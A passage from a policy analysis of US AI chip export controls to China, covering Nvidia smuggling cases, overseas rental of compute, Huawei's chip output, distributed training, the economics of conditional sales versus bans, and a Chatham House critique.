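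Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the company followed the law and never knowingly diverted chips. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the investigations said the company was not a target, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### What the sellers could have known

Huang told senators that the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". That fairly describes small resales, since a dealer who passes on a few dozen chips leaves little trace in the records of a company that sells millions.

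The two largest cases involved much more conspicuous buyers. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that one dollar in every 20 Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. Prosecutors say this company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Megaspeed imported more than half as many GPUs as CoreWeave had at the end of 2024, yet its LinkedIn profile listed at most ten employees. A seller could have asked either company for proof that it had enough buildings, electricity and paying customers.

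Nvidia also had some checks. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff. But it was unclear who at the company was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, while Teter told them that he was not.

Huang's public statements also lagged behind Nvidia's actions. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he said the company had found "no diversion". He testified that he learned of the decision to stop sales only later and could not remember when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. During part of this period he was having an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. He says he gave her no sensitive information, but the relationship was a conflict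 of interest and strengthens the case for independent customer checks.

This evidence suggests that a dominant seller could have checked its largest unfamiliar buyers at little cost, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia knew where the chips were going. Such checks would have covered most of the known diversion, but perhaps a smaller share of all diversion, because journalists and prosecutors find large schemes more easily than small ones.

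Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it. This may not have stopped the supply, since, according to trade records, a Malaysian sister company bought Nvidia equipment until February 2026. A private refusal to sell binds other suppliers only if they know about it and have to follow it.

### Renting chips abroad

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American law appeared to allow these rentals until the November 2026 rule on remote access.

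Nobody has a good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and other customers use much of that capacity. But it is almost 14 times the median estimate for smuggling, so if Chinese companies rented only a tenth of it, they would gain more compute than from smuggled chips.

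Evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers use restricted chips. *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of training hardware in the published weights of Chinese models and found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. Such traces can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them legally abroad.

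### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest legal source of AI compute in China, but its output is small by American standards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, another think tank. The same estimate puts American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, so Huawei would make 0.9% to 2.3% as much.

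If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's 2026 output is between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is 480,000. The two estimates rest on different methods, but on these figures smuggling brought China more compute in 2025 than Huawei will make in 2026.

The chips are also slower. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is slower than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. When Huawei announced the 950PR in 2025, it said the chip would perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100. Its planned memory could move 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with about 3.4 for the H100.

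Memory limits the number of chips as well as their speed. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese memory makers have less experience making it than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei can link more chips together to make up for their lower speed, but this requires more memory and more of SMIC's limited production.

Some of Huawei's past output used the TSMC chips it allegedly obtained through front companies, but its future output depends more on SMIC. Huawei says its next chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, but an early launch doesn't guarantee large volumes.

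### Training across many small sites

A developer could also avoid rules on large data centres by spreading a training run over many small ones. This is difficult because chips in one building normally exchange results after every training step, and internet connections are far too slow for that. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

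A common approximation for the compute used to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (weights), on a trillion tokens of text. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all the sites were in the United States. In 2026 another group described Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1's but still only a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

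The loss of time is therefore modest at this scale. If the loss stayed at 17% in a much larger run, a developer that needed 38,000 H100s in one building would need about 46,000 spread across many buildings. The model might also learn less from each operation, because the sites share their results less often.

Splitting a training run across many sites weakens rules triggered by a building's size or power use, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips required. A registry that tracked the owner of every chip would still cover them. Large companies can split a run more easily than a group of strangers on the internet because they can lay private fibre between their data centres, but regulators can also identify them much more easily.

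### Why a condition should leak less than a ban

The comparison with Russian oil suggested that modest conditions on a sale create a smaller market outside the rules than a ban does. For chips, the difference depends on four quantities: the chip's value to the buyer (V), its lawful price (P), the extra cost and risk of smuggling it (M), and the cost of meeting the condition (K).

Under a ban, smuggling pays if V > P + M.

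Under a condition, smuggling pays better than complying only if K > M.

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For an H100 with a lawful price of $25,000, M is then at least $12,500. A $50 location check adds far too little to the cost of a lawful chip to make smuggling worthwhile. If Nvidia passed on all of the US government's 25% cut of H200 sales to China, it would add $6,250 to a chip at that price, which is at most half of M.

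Events in 2025 fit this argument, though they don't prove it. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the United States allowed the sales again. But China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether smuggling recovered.

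Conditional sales of the H200 to China have been disappointing. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences case by case, with conditions that include independent checks and protecting supplies for American customers. These conditions have made approval difficult. Beijing is also reportedly reluctant to let companies buy the chips, and licence conditions can't bring Chinese companies under the rules if their own government doesn't want them to buy.

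K also varies greatly between buyers. It is close to zero for a company that trains a shopping assistant, but a developer planning a forbidden training run would have to give up the whole project to comply. A government that regards location checks as espionage may refuse them on any terms. A condition should therefore leak much less than a ban in total, but the buyers who still evade it would include those the rule was meant to stop, so a regulator couldn't treat a low leakage rate as proof of safety.

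A safety standard would also be harder to enforce if the ban stayed in place. Demand from China would sustain a smuggling market, and developers elsewhere could buy from it to avoid the standard. Replacing part of the ban with conditions would shrink that market but give China more computing power.

### Whether controls create competitors

Huang has long warned that export restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives to Nvidia. He also told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Nvidia would gain from looser rules, but his warning makes economic sense. A Chinese developer that can't buy an H200 has to use Huawei's hardware, and those orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips.

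It is hard to say how much the controls have contributed. China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022, and its reluctance to import the H200 suggests that it would favour Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit what Huawei can produce. Estimates for 2026 suggest that Huawei cannot make enough chips to supply the market that the controls have protected for it.

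A rival supply chain would do more lasting damage to a standard than smuggling does. A smuggled Nvidia chip still has its designer's identity and security features, but a Huawei chip would have such features only if Huawei or the Chinese government agreed. The standard's conditions could also create a rival supply chain if foreign buyers feared backdoors, though an open design and checks by an international body might reassure some of them.

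### Chatham House's case against relying on chips

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because smuggling is lucrative and hard to stop, and developers can compensate for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms. It adds that countries gain from using AI throughout the economy, often with smaller models that don't need the best hardware.

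Its main example is DeepSeek, whose models compete with American ones at a far lower price. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. DePue's findings cast doubt on that explanation for DeepSeek's latest models. If the findings are right, the company both improved its methods and used restricted Nvidia chips. The high prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled accelerators also suggest that hardware is still scarce and valuable to them.

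Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to combine thresholds on training compute, limits on who can use powerful models and for what, and identity checks by cloud providers, but it doesn't propose abandoning hardware rules. A developer would find it harder to avoid all three measures than any one. Two of the three depend on knowing who has large amounts of compute, so, like a hardware standard, they would work better if compute were concentrated.

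The institute's criticism of American policy is more damaging. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion rule and relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around rules that change so often. This instability would also weaken a safety standard that offered chips in return for compliance, because a country that accepted inspections could lose the promised chips after the next American election.
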